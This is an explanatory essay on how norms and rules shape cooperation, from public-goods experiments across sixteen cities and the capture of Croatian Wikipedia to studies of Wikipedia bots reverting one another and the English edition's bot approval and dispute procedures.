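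Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a similar game in ten Colombian villages whose residents depend on local resources. In five villages, the players could talk after the first ten rounds. In the other five, the researchers announced a limit on time spent in the forest, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a private penalty for exceeding the limit. Players under the limit took more than players who could talk. Ostrom treats this as evidence that outside rules can weaken voluntary restraint. But the comparison does not isolate that effect, because players under the limit also could not talk.

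Behaviour in these games may carry over to real resources. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt ran a related game with fishers on a Brazilian lake and then measured the holes in their nets. Fishers who contributed more in the game used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape.

### The same game in sixteen cities

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) provides the clearest human evidence on what happens when different communities have the same rules. In the study, 1,120 university students in 16 cities played the same game. The students were similar in age and social background, and most did not know each other.

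Groups of four played anonymously by computer for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a group project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so a selfish player always did best by contributing nothing. Each player earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if everyone kept everything. A player who kept all 20 while the other three contributed fully earned 44 and left them with 24 each.

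In a second version, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could then pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Nobody learned who had punished them. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 in each city.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
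| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five. Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston. Punishment nearly doubled contributions in Boston but did not change them in Muscat. Melbourne had the lowest contributions without punishment, but they almost tripled with it. The gap between the highest and lowest cities grew from 6.6 tokens without punishment to 12.3 with it.

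The difference came mainly from whom people punished. In every city, students punished free riders, who had contributed less than the punisher. In some cities, they also punished players who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. For example, a player who contributed 5 tokens might pay to punish one who contributed 15. In some cities, students punished these players as harshly as free riders.

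Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions. The rank correlation was −0.90, where −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reversed the other. Among groups within a city, too, each extra point of antisocial punishment went with a contribution about 1.3 tokens lower on average. One probable reason is that free riders have little incentive to contribute more if contributors get punished too.

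Revenge seems to explain much of this behaviour. Across all the cities, players who had received more punishment in one round engaged in more antisocial punishment in the next. They could not tell who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest other motives, such as resentment of people who seem too generous or a desire for everyone to behave alike.

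To measure norms separately from the game, the researchers used a survey that asks residents of many countries whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging can ever be justified. Students punished free riders more and cooperators less if they came from countries where people condemned these acts more strongly. Punishment of cooperators, known as antisocial punishment, was also lower where the rule of law was stronger, as measured by an index based on confidence in the courts, the police and contracts. Both measures were still linked to antisocial punishment when the researchers analysed them together.

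This changes the request game, in which ten operators share a service. There, restraint held if *c* + *pF* ≥ 8.4, where *c* is the felt cost of heavy use, *p* the chance of detecting it and *F* the loss from a suspension. That formula assumes that restrained operators are never suspended. If they are suspended with probability *q*, for instance because other operators retaliate, the condition becomes

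*c* + (*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ 8.4.

With no felt cost and a three-round suspension, a *q* of 10 percent raises the necessary detection rate from 28 to 38 percent. If restrained and heavy users are equally likely to be suspended, penalties don't discourage heavy use. A strong norm can therefore make enforcement more effective as well as partly replace it. Herrmann and colleagues similarly describe formal law and informal punishment as complements rather than substitutes.

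Their experiment meets most of the conditions for attributing a difference to norms. The task, the number of players and the software were the same everywhere, and the survey recorded the norms separately. But the researchers could not assign norms at random, and countries with different norms also differ in other ways. For example, antisocial punishment was also higher in societies where people rely more on close-knit groups. Students there may have treated the strangers in the experiment as outsiders, and might have behaved differently among people they knew.

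Broad labels for countries explain the results less well. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that the economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but notes that China does not fit this pattern. A bot operator's nationality would be an even rougher guide, since operators on one website may share norms that differ from those of their countries.

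### What makes governance polycentric

Governance is polycentric when several decision-making centres are partly independent and take account of one another. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea in 1961 in work on American cities. They stressed that formally separate authorities count as a system only to the extent that they compete, make agreements or use shared ways of settling disputes. Ten websites that never deal with one another therefore do not have polycentric governance, even though each makes its own decisions. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, adds that the authorities' areas of responsibility overlap.

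Elinor Ostrom's early research in California shows how a polycentric system works. Water companies, city utilities, oil companies and residents were drawing too much water from an underground basin near the coast, and seawater was getting in. With no single body in charge of the whole process, they met every month in a private water association, argued in court, and went to the legislature and then the voters to create a public district that would replenish the basin.

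Polycentric governance has clear drawbacks, though the police studies found little of the duplicated effort that critics expected. McGinnis takes blurred accountability more seriously. When several authorities share responsibility, citizens may not know whom to blame for a bad result, and the officials responsible are harder to remove. Citizens also spend more time and effort organising. McGinnis argues that better services often make up for these drawbacks, and points out that residents in more polycentric areas were more satisfied with their safety and their relations with the police. He does not estimate how often the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

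Another problem is that a community can formally let everyone take part in making the rules while a few powerful members decide them. Cox and colleagues found that several critiques of the third design principle raised this objection without opposing participation itself. McGinnis lists structural inequality among six typical failings of polycentric systems. He also warns that governance can become domination when those in power make rules for others and exempt themselves.

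### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) describes Wikipedia as polycentric too. Its language editions share a few basic principles, and a small number of people have powers across editions, but each edition otherwise writes and enforces its own policies and chooses its own administrators. This independence allowed a small group of administrators to control the Croatian edition from at least 2011 until 2020. They introduced far-right bias and disinformation. For example, the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatian fascists in the Second World War, called it a "collection and labor camp". The administrators blocked or banned editors who objected.

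The neighbouring Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions use the same software and closely related forms of one language, but they largely escaped capture. To find out why, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022: five editors of the Croatian edition, four of the Serbian, and six others, most of whom worked across editions. They identified three conditions that together made capture likely.

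The first was that the edition was worth controlling. The Croatian and Serbian editions were each read on about four million devices a month, and nationalist stories appealed to part of their audience. The Bosnian edition had about a quarter as many readers. Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia had about half as many, and an editor called it a place for "outcasts" from the national editions.

The Serbian edition was as attractive a target as the Croatian one, but it was more open to new leaders. One of its founders recalled making people administrators if they stayed for a month and letting them appoint others after two. Its editors also had mixed political views, which one of them thought had helped keep disputes from escalating. For a time, practically only one active person on the Croatian edition could appoint administrators. The ruling group there made decisions in private chats and chose friends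 for important positions. According to a volunteer who had worked on conduct cases, one of those friends fabricated technical evidence to clear a leader of the group.

The third condition was a lack of formal rules. The Serbian edition had rules for removing administrators, and voters in its administrator elections needed an account at least three months old and a certain number of recent edits. The voting requirements made it harder to win with fake accounts, a common tactic of the Croatian group. The Croatian edition's page on administrators gave no procedure for removing them, and there was no policy on when they could block someone. Its administrators still used rules against their critics. One editor described how easily they could label someone a bot, so even a rule meant to control automation can help a group silence people.

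This evidence has limits. Two former administrators who reportedly played key roles did not answer requests for an interview, so the account comes mostly from people who saw the capture as a threat. The evidence also rests mainly on one captured edition and a similar one that escaped, and the two differed in more than their rules. Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian 4.9 million, so the Serbian edition had more potential editors to resist a takeover. Kharazian and colleagues predict moderate risk for valuable editions that are closed but have formal rules, or are open but informal, but they did not study either kind in depth.

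The case still shows that local self-governance can fail for years while neighbouring communities on the same platform do well. Volunteers eventually got many of the Croatian administrators removed. A stronger central authority might have acted sooner, but it could also have overruled editions whose local rules were working. That would have gone against the seventh design principle, which is that users have the right to organise themselves.

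## Do bots clash more on some Wikipedias than on others?

Wikipedia's language editions run the same software and many of the same bots under different rules, so comparing how often their bots revert one another might show an effect of those rules. The best-known comparison is by Tsvetkova and colleagues, published in PLOS ONE in February 2017. The raw number of reverts differs widely between editions, but the most famous gap comes from how much the bots edit, and most of the reverts counted were probably routine repairs.

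### Thirteen editions and 1,549 bots

The data run from Wikipedia's launch in January 2001 to 2010 or, for some editions, 2011. Tsvetkova and colleagues collected 6,627 accounts that either had some spelling of "bot" in their names or held official bot status in August 2015. They checked the accounts' user pages, by hand where necessary, and removed the many vandals and ordinary editors, which left 1,549 bots, each tied to a human owner. They counted bots with the same owner as one, since these were usually successive versions of one program, and ignored reverts between a bot and its owner.

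The table gives Tsvetkova and colleagues' results for reverts between bots, from the version of their paper that they posted in 2016. The last column shows how many of the pairs with more than five reverts between them reverted each other about equally often.

| Edition | Bots | Reverts of other bots, per bot | Pairs with reverts in both directions | Well-balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 164 | 185 | 57% | 20% |
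| Arabic | 132 | 162 | 60% | 28% |
| English | 319 | 105 | 46% | 12% |
| Chinese | 151 | 103 | 59% | 22% |
| Japanese | 182 | 100 | 57% | 23% |
| Hebrew | 124 | 84 | 59% | 29% |
| Spanish | 204 | 72 | 53% | 22% |
| Romanian | 104 | 71 | 55% | 25% |
| Hungarian | 116 | 67 | 54% | 31% |
| Persian | 106 | 64 | 50% | 28% |
| French | 225 | 59 | 47% | 20% |
| Czech | 122 | 59 | 57% | 29% |
| German | 178 | 24 | 43% | 22% |

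Over the decade, the average bot on the Portuguese Wikipedia reverted other bots 185 times, compared with 24 times for the average bot on the German one. But a bot that edits more has more chances to overwrite another bot's work. In the published paper, Tsvetkova and colleagues write that the difference "disappears" once they account for the larger number of edits by Portuguese bots. For the gap to close completely, the average Portuguese bot must have made nearly eight times as many edits as the average German one.

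Geiger and Halfaker repeated the study with newer data and found something similar. In each of the seven editions they studied, including the German and the Portuguese, reverts of other bots made up between 0.5 and 1 percent of all bot edits to articles. By that measure, the highest rate was at most twice the lowest.

Comparisons between bots and people also need to account for how much each edits. Bots on English Wikipedia reverted one another 105 times on average, compared with 3 times for human editors, but bots edit far more. The share of edits that are reverts is smaller for bots than for people.

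### How two bots' reverts follow one another

Tsvetkova and colleagues also studied the pattern of reverts between each pair of bots, using three measures. Suppose bot A has reverted bot B *a* times, and B has reverted A *b* times. Imbalance is the share of reverts that the other bot did not return:

|*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*).

Reciprocity measures how often the two bots take turns. It is the number of times the reverting bot changes from one revert to the next, divided by the maximum possible, *a* + *b* − 1. In these examples, each letter shows which bot made a revert.

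| Sequence | Imbalance | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| ABABA | (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2 | 4/4 = 1 |
| AAAAB | (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| AAABB | (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The last row shows why both measures are useful. The totals in AAABB are as even as in ABABA, but the bots hardly alternate.

Latency is the mean of log₁₀ of the time in seconds between successive reverts. Gaps of one hour and 100 hours average out to ten hours on this scale, so one very long gap does not dominate. The typical gap was about a month for bots, while gaps for people clustered around two minutes, 24 hours and one year. The researchers suggest that bots are slower because they work through articles systematically and because policy limits their speed. Bots also reverted each other more evenly, whereas with people one editor usually did all the reverting.

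To compare editions, Tsvetkova and colleagues used k-means clustering, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups by similarity. They chose four groups: fast and one-sided, slow and one-sided, somewhat balanced, and well balanced. One standard check supported using four groups, but another indicated that the data do not fall into clear groups at all. They acknowledge this weakness and use the groups only as a convenient way to compare bots with people and one edition with another.

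The German and Portuguese editions look much alike on this comparison, although they are at opposite ends of the table. Somewhat balanced pairs make up 42 percent of the German total and 40 percent of the Portuguese, and well-balanced pairs make up 22 and 20 percent. The English edition is unusual in having few well-balanced pairs and more fast, one-sided pairs than any other edition.

In the six editions with the fewest bots, 25 to 31 percent of the pairs had well-balanced exchanges, compared with 12 to 23 percent in the other seven. Tsvetkova and colleagues take this as a sign that conflict is more likely where there are fewer bots. They find this surprising because a small group should coordinate more easily.

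But balance does not measure how much conflict there is, and having few bots could produce it without any conflict. Suppose bot B has just undone bot A's edit, and another bot will eventually undo B's. If all bots are equally active, the chance that this other bot is A is one in four in an edition with five bots and one in twenty in an edition with 21. Reverts would go back and forth between the same two bots more often in the edition with fewer bots, even if every revert were harmless.

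### The same links in every edition

Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained the links between language editions. The bots that reverted others most, such as Xqbot, EmausBot, SieBot and VolkovBot, were largely the same across editions. The articles with the most reverts between bots were also largely the same, and included those on Uzbekistan, Niels Bohr, Arnold Schwarzenegger and Pervez Musharraf. The articles that people fought over were mostly about local subjects and differed between editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement between bots happened across languages rather than within them.

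The thirteen totals are less independent than they look. If someone renamed an article and later restored the old title, link bots in the other editions changed their links and then changed them back, which could register as a revert in a dozen editions at once. The Portuguese edition could therefore have recorded reverts because two English editors disagreed about a title, even if the Portuguese community had excellent bot rules.

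The researchers suggest that the disagreements arise because editions name articles by slightly different conventions and because bot owners had no "formal mechanism for coordination". Geiger and Halfaker object to the second explanation. The English edition's Bot Approvals Group has existed in some form since 2004, and dozens of editions have their own bot policy or approval process. However, a group that approves a link bot for one edition does not necessarily coordinate it with link bots in the others, so both positions may be partly right.

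### How the gap became a finding about culture

The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think* (2017), came out the day after the paper and left out the adjustment for editing volume. It gives the figures of 24 and 185 and treats the German figure of 24 as a sign of "relative efficiency". Yasseri says in the release that "even the same technology leads to different outcomes depending on the cultural environment". He compares this to an automated car that drives differently on a German autobahn than in the hills of Tuscany.

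Tsvetkova had made a similar claim about the earlier version of the paper, writing that German bots fight less than Portuguese ones because their environments differ, even though "they are the same bots". The published paper is more careful. Its 2017 abstract replaces the 2016 statement that bots "exhibit cultural differences" with the weaker claim that bots in different cultural environments "may behave differently".

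Culture may well matter, but the study did not measure it. Tsvetkova and her co-authors did not survey bot operators or compare the editions' bot policies. They knew only each edition's language, which is a rough guide to culture because people from different countries, such as Brazil and Portugal, write the same edition. By contrast, the researchers who ran the contribution game in sixteen cities had a separate survey of attitudes to cheating.

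Luciano Floridi, another co-author, drew a different lesson in the Oxford Internet Institute interview. He said that even good mechanisms do not ensure a good outcome without rules or a normative framework that promotes collaboration. This is plausible, but all the bots in the study already worked under some kind of bot policy, so it could not compare them with bots that had none.

The press release also wrongly describes the English bots' 105 reverts as three times the human rate. People averaged three reverts each, so the ratio is about 35 to 1.

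News coverage presented the reverts as battles. *Wikipedia bots fight* (Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017), a critical review in Wikimedia's research newsletter, lists Wired, Sputnik and the BBC among the outlets that interviewed Yasseri. The Guardian's story, which Columbia Engineering reproduces, gives the unadjusted figures for the German, English and Portuguese editions. In *Even good bots fight and a typology of Internet bots*, Yasseri (2017) called the Guardian's coverage "the closest to ideal".

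The Guardian's main example, "one of the most intense battles", was between Xqbot and DarknessBot. In 2009 and 2010, Xqbot undid more than 2,000 of DarknessBot's edits, and DarknessBot undid more than 1,700 of Xqbot's. These reverts were spread over 3,629 articles, or about one per article, whereas two bots stuck in a loop would revert each other repeatedly on the same page.

### A repair that counts as a revert

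These two bots were repairing double redirects, the chains that form when someone renames an article to which other titles already redirect.

The Japanese–American relations article shows how this produces a revert. The page involved has the old, hyphenated title and contains only a redirect.

| Time | What people did | Where the old page pointed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | An editor replaced the hyphen in the article's title with a longer dash | Japan–United States relations |
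| February 2009 | A second editor put spaces around the dash, and Xqbot repaired the redirect | Japan – United States relations |
| Seven months later | A third editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot repaired the redirect | Japan–United States relations |

The page's text in the last row matches the text in the first, so DarknessBot's repair counts as a revert. If the third editor had chosen a completely new title, DarknessBot would have done the same job, but its repair would not have counted. The number of reverts therefore depends on how often people go back to an earlier title, and is a very poor measure of whether the bots interfere with each other.

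Even the people here were hardly in dispute. The second and third editors both cited Wikipedia's style guide, which had apparently changed in between.

### Sorting half a million reverts

Geiger and Halfaker built a new dataset to find out how many of the reverts were like this. It covered the English, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese editions up to the end of 2016. They identified bots by combining current and past records of official bot status with lists that Wikipedia's editors keep, rather than by searching for "bot" in account names, so they also caught bots with names like ArticleGrinder.

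They found 924,945 reverts between bots. About 39 percent were outside articles, often on pages where bots are supposed to remove one another's text. One English noticeboard had 54,946 of them, because some bots post reports of suspected vandals there and others delete each report once an administrator has dealt with it. The main analysis covers the 561,936 reverts in articles.

In 93.9 percent of these reverts, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted the other bot on the same article. Another 4.5 percent belonged to exchanges with one revert each way, and only 1.5 percent to longer ones. The earlier study found reverts in both directions for about half the pairs, but it combined all the articles on which two bots met. Xqbot and DarknessBot therefore count in that study as a pair with a long and even exchange, although they typically met only once on any given article.

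Most of the reverts were also slow. Half of them undid an edit at least 62 days old, and in the English edition half undid an edit at least 138 days old. Two bots reacting to each other's changes would usually be quicker, although a bot that runs only every month or two, like FrescoBot, can be in a real conflict even when its reverts are that slow.

Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by type using edit summaries, the short comments that explain each edit. The English edition requires bots to leave informative ones. They looked for common words and phrases, examined examples to see what the bots had been doing, and wrote more than 60 text patterns to label similar cases automatically. They checked random samples from each type and language and corrected patterns that matched the wrong edits. For instance, one pattern labeled every link with a language code as work on links between editions,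 but some bots used such links to refer to their own edition.

This method relies on the edit summaries that operators programmed their bots to write. When a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references, its summaries still described the edits as rescuing sources. The researchers caught that case because they looked at the edits themselves, but they could not do this for half a million reverts.

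Repairs to redirects and links between editions accounted for 95.8 percent of the reverts in articles. Only 3.5 percent were known conflicts, had the word "revert" in their summaries or fitted no pattern. Geiger and Halfaker therefore estimate that at most 4 percent were conflicts. From the 3.5 percent, they then kept only the reverts that undid an edit less than 180 days old and belonged to a repeated exchange on one page. This left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5 percent, which is their best estimate of the share that were conflicts.

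Both estimates assume that repairs to links and redirects are never conflicts. This is probably true of nearly all redirect repairs, but it is less certain for links, since two link bots could follow different rules about which articles match. About 16,500 link reverts were quick and repeated. If a tenth of them were conflicts, the best estimate would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 percent. Even if every quick, repeated revert of any type were a conflict, conflicts would make up only 5.5 percent of the total.

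Both researchers had been Wikipedia volunteers for over ten years and had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. This experience helped them understand the bots' work, but it may also have made them more inclined to defend it. They published their code and data, so others can check their labels.

*Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* (Newcomb and Mangane, 2021) also found that counts of reverts are misleading. It examined four busy bots on the English Wikipedia over three weeks in January 2019. Two mostly undid their own edits while updating lists and tables. A third, RonBot, had wrongly put football players in a maintenance category, and people reverted it. The fourth, AnomieBOT, tidied up other editors' contributions, and its edits disappeared when people removed those contributions. Newcomb and Mangane found malfunctions but no conflict between bots. However, they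 studied small samples from one edition, and most of the reverts were by people or by the bot that had made the edit, so their work cannot settle whether editions differ.

### Why the replication cannot rank the editions

The 3,007 possible conflicts are spread very unevenly.

| Edition | Known conflicts | "Revert" in the summary | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,722 | 168 | 355 | 2,245 |
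| Chinese | 0 | 121 | 67 | 188 |
| Spanish | 0 | 12 | 155 | 167 |
| Japanese | 0 | 4 | 145 | 149 |
| Portuguese | 0 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| German | 10 | 1 | 86 | 97 |
| French | 0 | 2 | 59 | 61 |

The data do not show whether bots really clash more on the English Wikipedia than on the other six editions. Possible conflicts make up 0.9 percent of the reverts between bots in English articles and 0.24 percent in the other editions together. Almost all of the difference comes from the known conflicts, and 1,722 of those 1,732 reverts are English. Geiger and Halfaker are native English speakers who have mostly worked on the English edition, and they write that their ability to investigate cases in other languages was limited. Similar conflicts elsewhere may be among the unclassified reverts, or the text patterns may have labelled them as routine work. The English edition may also have had more conflict.

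A single bug can also change the ranking. If German Wikipedia had had an incident like CyberBot II's, with 396 reverts, its total would have risen from 97 to 493, moving it from second-last to second place.

The German and Portuguese totals are almost equal, unlike the figures of 24 and 185. This comparison isn't adjusted for editing volume either, so it does not prove that the two communities managed their bots equally well. Quick, repeated reverts of links between editions, which the researchers treated as routine, were similarly common everywhere, ranging from about 2,060 in the Japanese edition to 2,910 in the German. Such similar numbers would be expected if most of these reverts had a common source outside any single edition.

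Like Tsvetkova and colleagues, Geiger and Halfaker did not measure norms, but they mention one trend that stronger governance might explain. In the English edition, the median time between a bot's edit and another bot undoing it rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. Real conflicts tend to involve quick reverts, so they may have become rarer as bot policies matured. But after links between editions moved to Wikidata in 2013, bots removed many old links, which would also have raised the median. The researchers offer both explanations without separating their effects.

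Bots on Wikipedia do sometimes undo one another's work for long periods, but this is rare among the reverts between them. There is no good evidence on whether norms make it more common in some editions than in others. Both studies concern simple scripts, which norms can affect only through the operator. Agents that can read a complaint and adjust might respond differently.

### A comparison that could find an effect of norms

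A better study would follow the same bot, doing the same task, in many editions, and would define a clash more strictly. Wikipedia records when people rename pages, so researchers could exclude every repair that follows a renaming and keep the cases in which two bots keep producing incompatible text when no page has been renamed. They should count each dispute once, however many reverts it contains, and record how long it lasted. Otherwise one bug with 396 reverts would outweigh dozens of smaller disputes. They should also count edits in several editions as one event if the same event triggered them.

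Bots can clash only on pages where more than one of them works, so the next step is to adjust for volume by dividing a bot's clashes by its edits on those pages. Suppose one bot makes 100,000 such edits in one edition and has 40 clashes, and makes 20,000 in another and has 4. The raw counts differ tenfold, but the rates differ only twofold, at 4 and 2 clashes per 10,000 of these edits.

With so few clashes, even that difference could be due to chance. If clashes occur independently, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.7 to 5.6, which includes 1, the value for no difference. If 20 such bots had a total of 800 clashes in the first edition and 80 in the second, with 20 times as many shared edits in each, the interval would narrow to between 1.6 and 2.5. The editions would then clearly differ, but the reason could still be something other than governance.

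The study would therefore need a separate record of how each community governs bots. People who read the language could compile it from the community's policies, approval requests and complaint pages, without knowing how often its bots clashed. For each year, they would note whether a new bot needed a trial, who could stop it, and how long operators took to reply to complaints. At least two people should do this independently for each edition, so that the researchers can see whether they agree. The record should cover what happened in practice, because many written policies are similar. Geiger and Halfaker note that other editions generally modelled their policies on the English edition's.

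The main limit is that the data cover only seven editions, so half a million reverts still provide only seven communities to compare. Many more editions have bots, and 154 of them keep lists that would help identify the bot accounts. Small editions without their own approval process rely on a stricter global one, so they could also be compared with editions that approve bots themselves.

Data on how editions changed over time would help most. If an edition began to require trials, researchers could compare the same bots' clashes before and after, and check whether clashes also fell in editions that had not changed their rules. Geiger and Halfaker have already released monthly counts of bot edits for their seven editions, along with the type, page, time and accounts for each revert between bots. Someone would still have to compile a record of how each edition governed its bots.

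## How Wikipedia's bot operators prevent and settle conflicts

Bot governance is better documented on the English Wikipedia than on any other edition. It starts before a bot first edits an article.

### From request to approval

Under Wikipedia's bot policy as of May 2024, an operator must first open a separate account for the bot. The account's name must make clear that the edits are automatic, usually by ending in "Bot", and its user page must prominently name the operator's own account. People who edit without an account have to register before they can run a bot. Operators may use a pseudonym, but anyone with a complaint can find the operator's account on the bot's user page.

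The operator then asks for permission on a public page. Each request covers a defined task, and a completely new task usually needs a new request. By February 2013, Addbot's operator was on his 32nd request. An operator has to show that the bot is harmless and useful, that it doesn't waste resources, and that other editors want the task done. In *Bots/Requests for approval/Hazard-Bot 18* (2013), for example, the operator explained that the bot would run continuously and would obey the tags that editors use to keep bots off a page. The operator had already made two test edits and reported a slight error in the first.

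Anyone can comment on a request. The Bot Approvals Group often asks operators to notify the editors a task will affect, because agreement among a few people on a quiet page has frequently led to controversy later. R. Stuart Geiger describes an early example, HagermanBot, in an essay in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Critical Point of View* (2011). The bot added missing signatures to comments on discussion pages. In December 2006, a member of the group asked for a demonstration and some technical details, and approved the bot about a day later without any other editor having joined the discussion.

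Signing comments was already a norm, and people sometimes added a missing signature by hand. But HagermanBot did it immediately for every unsigned comment, and a growing number of editors objected. They eventually agreed on a way for people to opt out. The quick review had shown that the code worked, but not that editors wanted the norm enforced so thoroughly.

Most bots go through a short trial in which the operator checks the edits and fixes any mistakes. In 2008, an editor on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page said trials typically lasted 50 or 100 edits. The group can skip the trial for simple tasks, especially if it trusts the operator.

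An approved bot usually receives a "bot" flag, which hides its edits from the default list of recent changes. This saves reviewers time but makes malfunctions harder to spot. The limit of twenty edits a minute and the required edit summaries partly make up for this by helping people who do check the bot's edits. The policy also restricts which tasks bots may do. For example, an unsupervised bot normally may not correct spelling, because it would sometimes change a word that was right in its context.

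### When an approved bot goes wrong

Someone who notices a problem with a bot should first write to its operator, who must answer promptly and politely or, if unable to, find someone who will. Many bots also have a stop button on their user page. If neither works, or the matter is urgent, the person should go to the administrators' noticeboard, where any administrator can block the bot.

Editors can also ask to have a bot's approval re-examined, which may lead to new conditions or to the approval being withdrawn. The Approvals Group can withdraw permission for a task but has no authority over the operator's conduct, which falls under Wikipedia's general dispute procedures. These steps resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions, although they depend more on how much trouble a bot is causing than on how often it has broken the rules.

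Wikipedia's bot rules were designed for programs that edit quickly. In March 2026 an editor blocked an agent built on a language model. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes a debate over whether the rules also cover agents that edit at a human pace.

Many small editions have no approvals group. An operator who wants to work on several of them can apply once for global bot status. Wikimedia's rules require the operator to show that several projects welcome the task, for instance by already having permission for it on five or more. Under Wikimedia's *Steward requests/Bot status* procedure, discussion of the request stays open for at least two weeks, and subscribed communities receive a message about it.

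Wikis created since November 2022 accept global bots unless their communities opt out. This spares small groups of editors from running their own approval process, but a community may get a bot that none of its members discussed.

### Four disputes

Geiger and Halfaker reconstructed four disputes in enough detail to see which parts of this system worked.

The approval process was unlikely to prevent the clash between Mathbot and FrescoBot over link formats. Each request describes one bot's task, so a reviewer would have had to remember that another bot wrote its links differently. A trial would probably not have helped either. If FrescoBot's trial had covered 100 pages drawn at random from a million with the same fault, the chance of including any of Mathbot's 54 index pages would have been about half a percent.

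The dispute ended when a developer acted on a message on a discussion page. It had lasted thirty months but produced only 41 reverts, none of which mattered to readers. Watching every pair of bots closely enough to catch it sooner would probably have been more trouble than the dispute itself. The policy now restricts edits like FrescoBot's, which change a page's code without changing what readers see. A bot needs specific approval to make such edits, and anyone who dislikes one should contact the bot's operator instead of reverting it.

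CyberBot II's bug did more harm. The bot was supposed to add links to archived copies of web pages that had disappeared, but it damaged references on 15 articles instead. CyberBot II and AnomieBOT reverted each other's edits 396 times in total, about 26 times per article.

The system worked because the operator was easy to reach and could stop the bot as soon as editors complained. The developer restarted it after the repair and posted a short explanation. But for up to four days, readers of the worst-affected article may have found an incomplete reference, depending on which bot had edited last. A rule requiring bots to stop after two reverts on one page would have ended the loop sooner. If the rule had stopped AnomieBOT first, though, the damage would have stayed on the page, and fewer people might have noticed it.

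RussBot and Cydebot reversed each other's edits even though both did what their operators intended. In August 2009, editors decided to rename the category "Super NES games" to "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games". An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles to the longer name but forgot to remove an old redirect from the longer name to the shorter one. RussBot, whose task was to follow such redirects, moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again.

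RussBot's developer was watching the bot closely and soon noticed the conflict. The developer removed the redirect and suggested that Cydebot's developer add a check for this mistake. The dispute led to a brief run of reverts and took some of the developer's time. It ended quickly because an operator investigated a problem that someone else had caused, though no written rule required it. Of the four cases, this is probably the best evidence that operators' norms matter.

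In the last dispute, the operators did disagree. Mathbot's index pages linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list several articles with similar titles. Members of a mathematics project used the index pages to coordinate their work. But Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links, and several bots replaced them. Mathbot restored them at its next update.

A member of the group that maintains disambiguation pages raised this with Mathbot's developer, who wanted the other bots to make an exception. The other bots' developers refused, saying that working lists did not belong among the encyclopedia's articles. The argument moved from the developer's discussion page to the mathematics project's page, and then to a separate discussion with an informal vote. Editors advertised that discussion widely to attract outsiders. After two months and 17,500 words, the participants agreed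 that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and keep separate lists for the project.

It helped that the two sides could take the dispute to a series of places, each with a wider audience. The result gave both sides most of what they wanted, but the debate took a lot of time. Reading all of it takes about 73 minutes at 240 words a minute, so if 30 people did, they spent more than 36 hours in total, not counting the time spent writing it. Some participants also began to take the argument personally.

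The approval process prevented none of these disputes, but it may have prevented others, which a search for disputes between running bots would miss. Wikipedia archives closed requests for approval, so researchers could count how often reviewers changed or declined a task because it would have clashed with another bot's. Without such a count, there is much better evidence that the system settles conflicts than that it prevents them.

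Even the evidence on settling conflicts may be too favourable. Geiger and Halfaker report that Wikipedians had already found and resolved every conflict the two researchers examined. But conflicts that nobody noticed are harder for researchers to recognise, because they leave only reverts and not the discussion that usually accompanies a resolved conflict. Some unnoticed conflicts could be among the 962 quick, repeated reverts that Geiger and Halfaker could not classify.

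### Wikidata and the links between languages

The four disputes were small compared with the work of maintaining links between language editions before Wikidata took them over in 2013. If a subject had articles in *N* languages and each article listed all the others, the total number of links was

*N*(*N* − 1).

Before Wikidata, an article that existed in 50 languages needed 2,450 links, because each version linked to the other 49. When someone renamed one version, bots had to update the other 49. Wikidata keeps all 50 titles in one central record, so a renaming requires only one change.

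Operators could not have reduced those 49 edits to one just by being more considerate. But moving to the new system required their cooperation, because the old link bots were still running. An editor commenting on a February 2013 report in The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's community newspaper, described a fear that bots that did not account for Wikidata would put back any links people removed. A member of Wikidata's staff replied that communities could start removing links if they wished, and that the first three launches had gone well overall.

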